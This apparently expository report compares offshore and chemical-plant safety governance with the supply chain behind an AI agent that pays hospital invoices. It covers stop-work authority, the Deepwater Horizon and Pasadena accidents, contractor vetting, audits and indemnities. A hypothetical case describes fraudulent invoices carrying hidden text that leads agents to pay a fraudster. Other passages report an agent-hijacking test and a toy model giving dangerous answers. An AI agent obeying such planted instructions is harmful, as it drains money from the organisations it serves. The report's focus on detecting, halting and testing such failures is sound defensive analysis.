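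The builder should also run the tests every week or so, even when no supplier has announced a change. That would catch some changes that a supplier considered too small to mention, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It would also give the builder something specific to report, such as "Your new version paid 9 of our 300 fraudulent invoices, and the old one paid none." A large supplier would find that much harder to dismiss than a general complaint, and more useful than a few testers' vague sense that something is off.

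## Who may stop the work and who has the final say

A warning does little good unless somebody who receives it can halt the work. In 2013 BSEE added two powers to SEMS, the US offshore safety rule. *Stop-work authority* lets anyone on a facility halt dangerous work. *Ultimate work authority* gives one person at a time the final say over the facility's operations, including the sole power to restart a stopped job.

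### How a stop works offshore

Under the current rule, as published in the eCFR, a stop goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who sees an imminent danger may tell the people doing the work to stop, or may refuse a task. This includes contractors' workers, and the operator's procedures must protect them all from reprisals.
2. The people who are told to stop must do so immediately.
3. The person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way.
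4. The person with ultimate work authority decides whether the danger has passed or never existed. Only then may the work resume.
5. Somebody records that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

The power to stop work covers dangers to life, of serious injury and of significant environmental harm. Some companies wanted to limit it to "significant" dangers, because most offshore work is somewhat dangerous. BSEE refused because significance is hard to quantify, according to the Federal Register (2013). One commenter wanted the job's immediate supervisor to authorise restarts, but BSEE preferred the person responsible for the whole facility. The supervisor may understand the job better but may also be the most eager to finish it.

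Stop-work authority depends on someone recognising the danger. The crew at Macondo believed the well was sealed, so they had no reason to call a stop. A written limit on the pressure reading would have applied whether or not anyone was alarmed.

### Two people in charge of one rig

The Deepwater Horizon was a ship as well as a drilling rig, and it used thrusters to stay above the well. Transocean had two commanders on board. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well. The master, or captain, was in charge when it moved between wells, and was supposed to take over in an emergency.

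The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) traces this arrangement of two commanders to a clerical error in the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered. Officials there had put it in the wrong vessel category. A US-registered rig of the same type could not have had two commanders.

The rig's operations manual allowed only one person to be in charge at a time. To hand over command, the two only had to say so, note the time and, if possible, announce the change over the loudspeakers. They did none of this on the night of the blowout.

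After the explosions, the master was on the bridge and the installation manager was below in a cabin. The subsea supervisor came to the bridge to activate the emergency disconnect system (EDS), which is designed to seal the well and release the rig. The master replied, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing." A BP well site leader at the control panel first said that the crew had shut in the well, but then told the supervisor to hit the button. The supervisor hit it and the panel appeared to respond normally, but there was no hydraulic power and the rig stayed connected.

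About five minutes later, the installation manager arrived and the master asked for permission to disconnect. The manager agreed. When the master gave the order, the supervisor replied, "I already hit it," meaning the disconnect.

The master did not need permission, but did not know that. The U.S. Coast Guard says only that the confusion "may have impacted" the decision to disconnect. This caution seems right, because the supervisor had already pressed the button and the master's request delayed nothing. A clearer chain of command would have helped only if it had led somebody to press the button while the system still worked.

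The bridge crew also had to decide whether to shut down the engines when the gas alarms sounded. An immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engine rooms, but nobody had trained the officer on watch to do this. It was also risky because the engines powered the thrusters, and without them the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well. It is nearly impossible to weigh those risks for the first time during a blowout, so somebody has to do it beforehand.

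People may also bypass a safety stop that triggers too often. The crew had bypassed an automatic power cut-off on the blowout preventer's control panel to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years".

The 2013 rule addresses the confusion over command by requiring the operator to make sure everyone knows who has ultimate work authority, including when it passes to somebody else. In an emergency, the person with that authority may take whatever action they judge most effective.

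### Where the drilling contractors wanted the authority to sit

The drilling contractors' association supported both powers in principle but objected to how the regulator planned to assign the final say. BOEMRE, BSEE's predecessor, had proposed in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2011) that the operator choose a person on each facility or rig to have the final say, taking into account the Coast Guard's rules on who is in charge of a vessel.

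IADC's *Revisions to Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2011) argues that this would not work where several facilities operate together. Its example is the Cascade/Chinook development in the Gulf, which combined seabed equipment, a floating production vessel and shuttle tankers, and might temporarily include a drilling rig. The person in charge of a visiting vessel would not always be the right person to direct the whole operation. The association wanted the operator to be free to assign the authority as the work required, and to record the choice in the well's interface document.

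It also raised the awkward questions of who decides when people may return to a platform they left because of an approaching storm, and who has the final say when a rig drills over a platform where another crew is working.

BSEE accepted part of the argument. The final rule requires the operator to identify, by post or by name, one person with authority over all the facilities in a joint operation. But BSEE insisted that this person be on site, even at platforms that normally have no crew. That makes sense for a fire on a platform, but is harder to apply to a group of vessels and seabed wells, since nobody can be on all of them at once.

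### Why people hesitate to stop work

Some commenters who wanted stop-work programmes to stay voluntary told BSEE that workers in past offshore accidents had hesitated to stop work because they feared reprisals. BSEE replied that a compulsory programme was necessary to promote safety and make sure everyone knew their responsibility. The rule protects workers against reprisals, but that may not reassure someone whose contract ends next month. The two sections on these powers also don't require operators to tell BSEE how many stops occur, so it is hard to tell from the rule's paperwork whether people use the power to stop work.

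Research from outside the offshore industry suggests that whether workers stop a job depends only partly on courage. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found that it also depends on procedures, social pressures and technical conditions. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that workers at a water utility stopped often, but mostly to decide how to do the job rather than to prevent an accident. Procedures rarely prompted these stops. If this is also true offshore, a company that counts only formal stops will miss most of them, and posters about stop-work authority may have little effect.

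Evidence about contractors' workers in particular is scarce. A practitioner quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, says workers can stay silent because they are new to the job or the crew, feel intimidated or face peer pressure. Contractors' workers are often new to a site, and they would be interrupting the customer who pays their employer. They probably hesitate more than the customer's own staff, but this is an inference.

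People can be silenced easily. In the near miss on the Sedco 711, a right to stop work would have helped only if the employee who reported the extra fluid had been willing to reject the driller's explanation.

### Who can halt an AI agent

Several companies can halt the hospitals' invoice agent, but each would stop a different amount of work. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume someone is awake and knows what to do.

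| What stops | Who can stop it | Likely speed | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | Hospital, builder, orchestrator or bank | Seconds, if software holds it before it leaves | One supplier, who waits |
| One hospital's agent | Hospital, builder or orchestrator | Minutes | That hospital's other suppliers |
| All of the builder's agents | Builder or orchestrator, or the model provider by suspending an account | Minutes to hours | Every hospital using the product |
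| A whole model | Model provider | Minutes to hours | Every business that relies on the model |

The narrowest stop that works is usually best. Withdrawing a model because of one fraud could interrupt unrelated services, perhaps including one that a hospital uses for patients. But if the model itself has a dangerous weakness, stopping one agent at a time would be too slow.

A model provider's stop might also fail to stop the agent. Some orchestration software switches to another model when the first is unavailable, so the agent could carry on paying invoices with a model the builder had never tested. Cutting off the agent's access to the bank is more reliable because it works whichever model is running.

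An agent also needs an orderly way to stop. Suppose it halts just after the bank accepts a payment but before the hospital's accounts record it. When the agent restarts, it may find the invoice marked unpaid and pay it again. A better design blocks new payments but finishes recording those already sent. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act will require a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The ordinary invoice agent is not high-risk, so its builder has to plan for a safe stop without that requirement.

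### When a supplier cuts off a builder

OpenAI used its power to suspend a customer in November 2025. A US consumer group, the PIRG Education Fund, had tested a talking teddy bear called Kumma, made by FoloToy and running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told the testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sex in detail. OpenAI told the group it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy took its products off sale for a safety review. Later that month, FoloToy said it was selling toys again after a week of review and testing.

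An outside group found the problem, although FoloToy was responsible for the toy and OpenAI for the model. OpenAI could act quickly once it knew, but suspending an account cuts off a company's access to the models for every product, not just the dangerous conversations. That was easy to justify for a toy, since nobody is harmed when a teddy bear stops talking. Suspending the invoice agent's builder would leave many hospitals that had done nothing wrong unable to pay suppliers automatically.

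Suppliers can also use this power for commercial reasons. In June 2025, the coding software company Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models. Its chief executive said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A supplier is entitled to choose its customers, but the interruption also affected Windsurf's users.

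Fear of suspension could discourage builders from reporting incidents. A builder that tells its model provider about fraudulent payments admits that its product went wrong and might lose access as a result. It is in much the same position as a contractor's worker who fears that stopping a job will end the contract. A provider that wants early reports could promise not to suspend a builder merely for reporting an incident, while keeping the right to stop an agent that is still causing harm.

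### The invoice agent at two in the morning

Suppose a fraudster has sent invoices containing hidden text to 20 hospitals. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, each hospital's agent starts paying one fraudulent invoice of £4,200 every half hour, all to the same new account. Together the hospitals lose £168,000 an hour. By 8 a.m., when a finance clerk first looks at a bank statement, they have lost about £1 million.

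A single hospital is unlikely to notice anything overnight, because its agent has made only a few payments of ordinary size. The model provider sees nothing unusual either. The builder or the orchestrator could notice that 20 hospitals are paying the same new account, but only if one of them has set up an alarm. Software could, for example, hold any payment to a new account that two other hospitals have already paid that night. This would limit the loss to £8,400, provided the payments didn't all leave at once.

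A genuine new supplier would sometimes set off the alarm and have to wait until morning. One such delay would do little harm, but if it happened every night, somebody would probably switch the alarm off, as the rig's crew did with their power cut-off.

The alarm should also wake the builder's on-call engineer, who can halt every hospital's agent. If the engineer doesn't answer, the orchestrator's night staff need advance permission to do the same. A hospital's night manager should be able to cut off the agent's bank access without asking anyone, but needs to know how. All of them should act first and discuss it afterwards. A fraudster could disrupt the service with false calls, so the orchestrator might hold one hospital's payments after a single call but ring back on a known number before halting everyone's.

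By three o'clock the payments have stopped, and genuine suppliers expect their money in the morning. Payments to familiar accounts could resume fairly soon, once somebody has compared the hospitals' accounts with their bank records. For new accounts, one named manager at the builder should have the final say, because the builder is responsible for the whole product. That manager must be awake and able to see the records, but needn't be in the office.

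The manager should not be able to overrule everyone else's stop. Each hospital decides whether to restore the agent's bank access, and the model provider decides whether its model is fit to use. Before restarting, the manager should know how the fraud worked, test the repaired agent on the same invoices, and tell the hospitals in writing what has changed.

At a very small firm, the manager and the engineer who made the repair may be the same person, who may have slept only three hours. A hospital could reasonably keep its bank access closed until someone other than that person has checked the test results.

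## How process plants select and check their contractors

A company can avoid some emergencies by choosing its suppliers carefully and checking their work. Chemical plants and refineries have long had to do this, because they hire other companies to maintain and rebuild equipment that contains flammable or toxic material. In the US, 29 CFR 1910.119(h) sets out the duties that plants and contractors have to each other. It is part of the 1992 process safety management rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces. Unlike the offshore welding rules in the Black Elk case, it gives duties directly to contractors.

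### One valve at Pasadena

On 23 October 1989, an explosion at the Phillips 66 polyethylene complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers and injured more than 130. The complex had 905 employees of its own and about 600 contract workers, according to OSHA's *Implications for Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* (1990). One contractor, Fish Engineering and Construction, regularly did key maintenance jobs, including the one under way that day.

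The plant made the plastic in long pipes filled with hot, pressurised gas. Particles of plastic sank into side pipes called settling legs, which often clogged. To clear a leg, workers closed a valve at the top, took the leg apart and removed the blockage while the reactor kept running. With the leg open, only that valve held back the gas. During the job on 23 October the valve opened, and more than 85,000 pounds of gas escaped and exploded within two minutes.

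Phillips's own rules and industry practice called for a second valve or a solid plate across the pipe, but the plant had adopted a weaker procedure, according to HSE's *Phillips 66, Pasadena, USA. 23rd October 1989*. The valve's air hoses were also connected the wrong way round, so air meant to close the valve opened it.

Accounts differ on why the hoses were attached. HSE reports that nobody disconnected them before the work, although the site's procedures required it. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Phillips Homes In on Pasadena Blast Cause*, Phillips said that workers had disconnected them and locked the valve the Saturday before, and that somebody later reversed both steps. Either way, a second barrier would have made the mistake much less dangerous.

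Phillips's safety staff and outside consultants had already found unsafe conditions at the plant, but the company had largely ignored their audits. OSHA also raised the problem of "diffused responsibility" at sites where contractors work. It proposed penalties of about $5.7 million for Phillips and $730,000 for Fish. Fish's penalty was mainly for working in the plant without the necessary permits for vehicles and for "hot work", such as welding. HSE found that Phillips had not enforced an effective permit system for anyone, so neither company was doing its part to check permits. The Los Angeles Times article *Phillips Will Pay Record OSHA Fine for Refinery Blast* reports that Phillips later agreed to pay a record fine and that OSHA stopped calling the violations wilful.

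### The study of contract workers

After the explosion, OSHA gave the John Gray Institute at Lamar University in Texas $1.3 million to study contract work in the petrochemical industry. The researchers surveyed plant managers, 600 direct employees, 600 contract workers and 300 contracting firms, and examined nine plants in detail. Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991) summarises the results.

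Contract workers put in 32% of the hours in normal periods and 54% during turnarounds, when a plant shuts down for major maintenance. They did some of the most dangerous jobs but had less safety training and experience than direct employees. Among contract workers, 45% had been in the industry for five years or less, compared with 16% of direct employees. In 1989, 10% of contract workers and 7% of direct employees had an injury that led to lost time or lighter duties.

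Many plants paid little attention to safety when they chose a contractor. About 38% of the industry's employees worked at plants with no formal procedure for considering safety in that choice. Only 40% of contractors said they submitted injury statistics when bidding, and 34% said they submitted information about their safety programmes.

Contractors' injuries were also missing from the industry's figures. If a contractor's welder was hurt at a refinery, the injury could count towards the construction industry's statistics. Frazier (1991) told Congress in *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* that the petrochemical industry therefore had a below-average official injury rate, and that OSHA did not single it out for inspections as a high-hazard industry. A plant could improve its record by giving its most dangerous jobs to contractors.

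The injury comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on workers' own reports and because people in riskier jobs will be hurt more often however well their employer trains them. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had teams from two Texas universities review the study, and the teams advised treating it with "extreme caution" because of problems with its design, data and analysis. The association's members had an interest in the outcome, but the study's own peer reviewers criticised it too. OSHA decided not to base its rule on the study.

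### What each company must do

OSHA's first draft, reprinted in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1991), would have required the plant to ensure that contractors' workers were trained. Many companies objected that training was the contractor's job. One pipeline company pointed out that a contractor may be larger than its customer, and that the customer is paying for expertise it lacks. OSHA's final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), requires the contractor to train its workers and the plant to check that it does.

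The paragraph covers contractors who do maintenance, repairs, turnarounds, major renovation or specialist work on or next to a hazardous process. It leaves out caterers, cleaners and others whose work doesn't affect process safety.

| Subject | The plant must | The contractor must |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Obtain and evaluate information on the contractor's safety record and programmes | No separate duty |
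| Hazards | Tell the contractor about known fire, explosion and toxic release hazards related to the job | Tell its workers about them, and warn the plant of hazards that its work creates or that it finds |
| Emergencies | Explain the emergency plan | Teach its workers the relevant parts |
| Training | Periodically evaluate whether the contractor is meeting its duties | Train each worker, and record the date and how it checked that the worker understood |
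| Access and site rules | Control who enters, works in and leaves process areas | Make sure its workers follow the plant's rules |
| Injuries | Keep a log of contract workers' injuries and illnesses in process areas | No separate duty |

A plant may still hire a contractor with a poor record, but OSHA expects the plant to respond to any weakness it finds, for instance by supervising the contractor more closely or tightening access rules. Controlling access also lets the people who run a process know who is working on it. The injury log partly corrects the statistical problem, since each plant now has a record of everyone hurt there.

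The contractor's duty to warn the plant was not in OSHA's first draft, but companies and other participants supported it when OSHA asked whether to include it. The SEMS guidance has no such duty for offshore contractors.

The plant's duty to inform is limited, because a company can warn contractors only about hazards it knows of. A general warning may not help much. Fish's crew presumably knew that the gas was flammable. It would have been more useful to tell them that only one valve separated them from the reactor, and how to make sure it could not open.

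Contract workers also lacked practical information in a 2021 accident at LyondellBasell's complex in La Porte, Texas. They were removing an actuator, the device that turns a valve, from a line containing pressurised acid, and they also undid bolts that held the valve's cover in place. The acid escaped and killed two of them. CSB's *Fatal Release of Acetic Acid and Methyl Iodide Mixture* (2023) reports that the valve's design made the mistake easy and that the workers lacked the procedures and training to do the job safely. Somebody needed to show them which bolts to leave alone, because a data sheet on acetic acid would not include that information.

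Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a plant from training or directing its contractors' workers. Research by the economist James Rebitzer, summarised by the Upjohn Institute, found that petrochemical plants left most training to contractors in order to avoid liability, although contractors did it less well. The more closely a plant directs a contractor's workers, the easier it may be for an injured worker's lawyer to argue that the plant was the worker's real employer. OSHA's rule leaves training to the contractor, so a lot depends on how seriously the plant takes its periodic evaluations of the contractor.

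The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule that also protects people outside the plant. Its contractor section, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *68.87 Contractors* (2024), closely follows OSHA's. In 2024 the EPA added other requirements, including third-party audits for plants that have had an accident. In February 2026 it proposed changing many of these additions, including the audits (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). The comment period has closed, and in August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The basic contractor duties, which are much older than the 2024 additions, will probably survive because one aim of the proposal is to bring the EPA's rule closer to OSHA's.

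### Does vetting pick out safer contractors?

The best available evidence suggests that a contractor's past injury rate predicts its current one, at least for ordinary injuries. *Contractor Safety Prequalification* (Philips and Waitzman, 2013) used records from a company that vets contractors for many clients. If one contractor had twice another's past rate of injuries that kept people off work, its current rate was 87% higher on average. Past injuries were a better predictor than whether the contractor now had a safety director or a programme to change workers' behaviour.

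Vetting may also encourage contractors to improve. Among 114 contractors, those whose clients set twice as many safety requirements had 16% lower injury rates, other things being equal. Philips and Waitzman think contractors learn from these requirements. Another possible explanation is that demanding clients attract contractors who are already careful.

In their surveys, about 14% of contractors failed the vetting. A stricter standard would exclude more contractors, but with fewer companies bidding for the work, the price could rise. Vetting is also expensive because a client has to examine many companies it will never hire. One solution is to share the cost. If 20 plants each vet the same five contractors, the contractors fill in 100 questionnaires in total, compared with five if the plants use one vetting service. Another solution is to check every bidder lightly and look closely only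 at those likely to get the job.

None of this shows that vetting prevents major accidents. The data cover injuries that cost working days, which are mostly personal safety matters, and there are too few explosions to test whether a contractor's record predicts one. (The research was partly funded by ORC Worldwide, a consultancy that had urged OSHA to strengthen its contractor rules.)

### Who checks the work, and who pays

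After hiring a contractor, a company can audit it directly, bring in an outside auditor, or have an independent specialist examine the equipment, and these checks cover different things.

| Check | Who usually pays the checker | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own audit of a contractor | The client | Work that breaks the client's rules | Faults in the client's own plans and procedures |
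| A third-party audit, as under SEMS | The operator under audit | Missing procedures, training or records | Whether a particular barrier works, and sites the auditors don't visit |
| Independent examination of equipment or a well | The company responsible for it | Faults in a particular valve, blowout preventer or well design | Late changes, human mistakes and anything outside the examiner's list |

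A client's staff know the plant and can return as often as they like, but they may not want to report a problem that would stop production. If they do report it, someone still has to act on the report, and the audits at Phillips were ignored. Some clients do little checking, as North Sea regulators found when they audited drilling companies.

SEMS requires offshore operators to have an accredited outside firm audit their safety management system every three years. The lead auditor must have no ties to the operator, but other team members may be its employees. The auditors can tell whether the operator has a procedure for evaluating contractors and has followed it, but they are unlikely to discover individual mistakes, such as a valve's hoses being connected backwards.

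An independent examiner might have caught some of the faults at Pasadena and Macondo. Britain requires the owner of an offshore installation to have independent, competent people examine its safety-critical equipment. A well's operator must have the well examined similarly, starting with its design. The examiner may work for the same company, but must be independent of the people responsible for the work. At Pasadena, an examiner who compared the settling leg with Phillips's own rules would have seen that it needed a second barrier. At Macondo, the CSB found wiring faults in the blowout preventer that earlier testing had not revealed, and an examiner who tested each part separately might have caught them. But an examiner on shore could hardly have stopped the crew from explaining away a pressure reading on the evening of the blowout.

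In most of these arrangements, the company being checked chooses and pays the checker, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the customer. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

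Offshore safety auditors work under different rules, so the results may not fully carry over. Judging a safety management system is also harder than measuring chimney smoke. But that difficulty probably gives safety auditors more room to be lenient, because nobody can easily repeat their assessment.

### What a small builder can learn about its model provider

The firm that sells the invoice agent is an extreme case of a customer hiring a much larger expert. It can read the model provider's documentation and published test results, ask for security reports and certificates, and look up past incidents. But it cannot send an inspector, and the provider may not answer a questionnaire from such a small customer.

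Before choosing a model, the firm can run the same 300 fraudulent invoices through its agent with each of the leading models. A chemical plant can't compare contractors this way, because it can't ask rivals to dismantle the same reactor as a trial. If the agent pays nine of the invoices with one model and none with another, the firm learns more about this hazard than it would from any certificate. But even a score of zero applies only to invoices like those in the test, and a fraudster will try to write a different kind.

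Vetting is most useful when the customer can switch to another supplier. The firm can choose among a few model providers, but it can't expect any of them to change its practices to win such a small contract. It has more bargaining power over the orchestrator because there are more orchestrators than model providers, and a hospital has even more over the firm.

### What a model provider can learn about thousands of builders

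A provider knows who pays the bills and can see much of the traffic, unless it has agreed not to keep it. It can require builders to accept a usage policy, and it can use software to look for signs of abuse. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before they could use certain models. Verification helps keep out criminals and makes banned customers easier to recognise, but it doesn't show whether an honest builder has set a sensible payment limit.

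The provider also has less reason than a plant to be strict, because builders are its customers and it loses a sale whenever it rejects one. A plant pays its contractors, so it loses little by turning one away if others are available.

Inspecting thousands of small firms would be impractical, but a model provider could vet builders in layers, as some plants vet contractors. It might ask every builder to state what its product can do, and require only those whose agents can move money, delete data or affect patients to show how they limit the damage. The provider would also learn about uses it might otherwise miss, such as hospitals paying invoices with its model. Some builders would give false answers, but those answers would at least be on record if something went wrong.

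### What outside tests and certificates cover

Companies that sell AI can already offer customers several kinds of outside assurance, but most of it covers the model or the company, and very little covers the finished product.

| Assurance | Who does the work | What it covers | Does it test the assembled product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside model evaluation | A government institute or a specialist laboratory | Dangerous abilities, and how easily people can defeat the safeguards | Occasionally |
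| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification firm that the supplier pays | How the supplier manages its AI work | No |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm that the supplier pays | Controls on security and, if the supplier chooses, matters such as privacy | Not normally |
| Vendor questionnaire | The supplier itself | Whatever the customer asks | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Outside auditors and testers | The controls on an agent and its resistance to attack | Yes |

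Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test leading models, mainly for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers of the most capable models should also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. These tests matter a great deal to the public, but a hospital can't use them to determine whether its agent will pay a fraudulent invoice.

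OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent, CAISI could take over a user's session about half the time. The attack depended on the software around the model, so testing the model alone would not have found it. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which was possible partly because it made both the model and that software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found few outside tests of complete agents.

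ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Much like a SEMS audit, the certificate shows that the company has a system for assessing and dealing with risks and that an outsider has checked it, but it does not grade any model. A SOC 2 report describes particular controls in more detail and can cover how they worked over several months.

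Builders could easily overlook that a SOC 2 report may exclude the controls of the supplier's own suppliers, and that it also lists the controls customers are expected to provide. An orchestrator's report might therefore leave out the model provider's controls and list restricting the agent's tools as the builder's job. The builder should read the list of customer controls first, because it is one of the few places where a supplier writes down its assumptions about other companies. This makes it much easier to notice when each company is relying on the other for the same control.

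Questionnaires take little effort, and the Cloud Security Alliance has published a standard one for AI, so suppliers don't have to answer different questions for every customer. But suppliers are assessing themselves, and almost all of them will say yes when asked, "Do you protect against prompt injection?" It is harder to answer "How many of your last 300 test attacks succeeded, and on which version?" without running the tests.

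AIUC-1, a standard for agents launched in 2025, comes closest to independent examination. Certified companies must have outsiders attack the agent and repeat the tests at least every three months. This improves on a certificate that covers only management. However, a model or a hidden instruction can change several times in that period, and a test of the builder's standard product may not reflect how a particular hospital has set it up.

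Twenty of the hospitals could pay for the invoice agent's missing test from a common fund, choose a tester and have a second tester repeat a sample of the work, much as in the Gujarat experiment. The tester would send fraudulent invoices through the complete agent, using dummy bank accounts, and report to the hospitals and the builder at the same time. The tester would need permission from the orchestrator and the model provider, whose terms may forbid attempts to defeat their safeguards. A builder that wanted the hospitals' business would have good reason to obtain that permission before the hospitals signed.

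## Indemnities, insurance and penalties

A company has more reason to pay for tests and other barriers if it would lose something when they fail. Contracts determine in advance who bears many of these losses. Offshore, each company usually bears the losses from damage to its own property and injuries to its own employees, regardless of who caused the accident.

### How a knock-for-knock contract works

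In a "knock-for-knock" contract, each company bears the loss of its own people and property, even if the other company was at fault. The operator usually also bears the cost of pollution from the well. The contract divides losses this way through releases and indemnities. A *release* gives up a claim, so a drilling contractor whose rig burns cannot sue the operator for a new one. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's liability, so if one of the contractor's crew sues the operator over an injury, the contractor pays.

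Suppose a blowout causes $925 million in losses, and the drilling contractor is 80% to blame. The sums below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Loss | Contractor's share by fault | Operator's share by fault | Contractor's share, knock-for-knock | Operator's share, knock-for-knock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rig and contractor's crew: 320 | 256 | 64 | 320 | 0 |
| Well and operator's staff: 105 | 84 | 21 | 0 | 105 |
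| Pollution: 500 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Total: 925 | 740 | 185 | 320 | 605 |

If the operator were 80% to blame instead, the last two columns would stay the same. That makes insurance much simpler, because the contractor knows what its rig is worth and how many people it employs, but can hardly estimate the value of every beach and fishery that a spill might reach. The companies also have less reason to sue each other, since proving fault wouldn't change who pays.

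Critics object that a company will take less care if somebody else pays for its mistakes. Suppose better training would cost the contractor $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of this blowout from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The training would save $4.6 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. If the contractor had to pay according to fault, it would save $3.7 million of this and would buy the training. Under knock-for-knock, it would save only $1.6 million, which is less than the training costs. The operator would save the other $3 million and should be willing to pay for the training, but only if it knows that the crew needs it.

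Defenders of these contracts reply that they help companies cooperate. Christopher Evans, a lawyer, argued in 2010 that when fault doesn't decide who pays, a company can help write a safety policy without worrying about increasing its liability. That would also ease the legal fears that make contractors cautious about bridging documents. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with accident figures.

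### Which losses BP had to cover

BP's contract with Transocean mostly followed the knock-for-knock pattern. Its main clauses appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012). Transocean was responsible for its crew, its rig and any pollution from fuel and other liquids it kept on board. BP was responsible for all other pollution connected with the work, including oil from the well. The indemnities applied regardless of cause and expressly covered gross negligence.

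One clause gave Transocean a modest financial incentive to drill carefully. If its negligence ruined the hole, BP could make it drill a new one at 80% of its normal rate. At a hypothetical rate of $500,000 a day, a 30-day redrill would cost Transocean $3 million in lost fees.

After the blowout, fishermen, hotels and many others claimed compensation. BP accepted that it had to cover Transocean for ordinary negligence, but argued that public policy forbids an indemnity for gross negligence. Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs* (2012) indicates the sums involved.

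Judge Carl Barbier ruled on 26 January 2012. BP had to cover compensation that Transocean owed to others for oil from the well, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. It did not have to cover three other things:

- Punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim
- Civil penalties under the Clean Water Act
- Transocean's legal costs of proving that BP owed it an indemnity

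Barbier reasoned that an indemnity for compensation does not hurt the victims, who can still collect from somebody. A release, which gross negligence does invalidate, is different because it leaves the injured company with nothing. BP and Transocean were also sophisticated companies with "roughly" equal bargaining power, although BP's stock market value in 2011 was about eight times Transocean's.

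Penalties exist mainly to punish and deter. If Transocean could pass its penalty to BP, it would escape the punishment it deserved. Courts also set Clean Water Act penalties partly according to the polluter's conduct and finances, so a penalty set for one company could be far too large or too small for another.

Barbier reached the same result on compensation, punitive damages and Clean Water Act penalties in his 31 January ruling on Halliburton's contract (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Order and Reasons*, 2012). BP had accused Halliburton of hiding information about its cement tests. Barbier agreed that fraud could void an indemnity, but left open whether it had voided Halliburton's, because the facts were in dispute.

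BP and Transocean both claimed to have won, each emphasizing the part of the ruling it liked. BP (2012) said that "contractors will be held accountable for their actions", while Transocean welcomed the ruling as support for the industry's "long-established model for allocating risks", according to Energy Digital's *BP Denied Part of Gulf Spill Costs from Transocean*.

Barbier also thought the mutual promises weakened the argument that the indemnity encouraged carelessness, because a grossly negligent act by Transocean could harm Transocean as easily as BP. The Macondo blowout, which destroyed Transocean's rig and killed nine of its workers, partly supports this. The crew is unlikely to have taken less care because BP would pay for the pollution. The indemnity could have had more influence on managers on shore, who decided how much to spend on training and maintenance.

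### Who was at fault and who paid

In September 2014, after a trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) found BP reckless, and Transocean and Halliburton negligent. It assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. Judge Barbier did not base these shares on the number of mistakes each company made. Transocean had made many, including misreading the pressure test, closing the well too late, failing to send the gas overboard and maintaining the blowout preventer poorly.

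But BP contributed to most of these failures. It chose the leftover spacer, told the crew to watch the kill line instead of the drillpipe, and had final responsibility for interpreting the test. BP also had time to think about its choices, whereas Transocean made its later mistakes within minutes, as the crew tried to stop a disaster BP had largely set in motion.

Halliburton's 3% share of the fault was for failing to notice the flow from the well. Barbier called its conduct over the cement "egregious", citing the destruction of computer simulations among other things, but assigned no fault for it because he found that the unstable cement had not caused the blowout.

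These percentages did not decide who finally paid. Barbier held that the indemnities for both contractors were valid. Transocean was liable to the government for the cost of removing the oil, for example, but the indemnity passed that bill to BP. On paper, then, a company with 30% of the fault could end up with none of this cost. (Indemnities did not keep every contractor's bill down. Halliburton agreed in 2014 to pay about $1.1 billion to settle private claims.)

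Barbier also refused to let Transocean use an old shipping law that can limit an owner's liability to the value of its vessel after the accident, which would be very little for a sunken rig. The limit doesn't apply if the owner knew or should have known about the failings that caused the accident, and Transocean knew that its crews lacked training in sending gas overboard.

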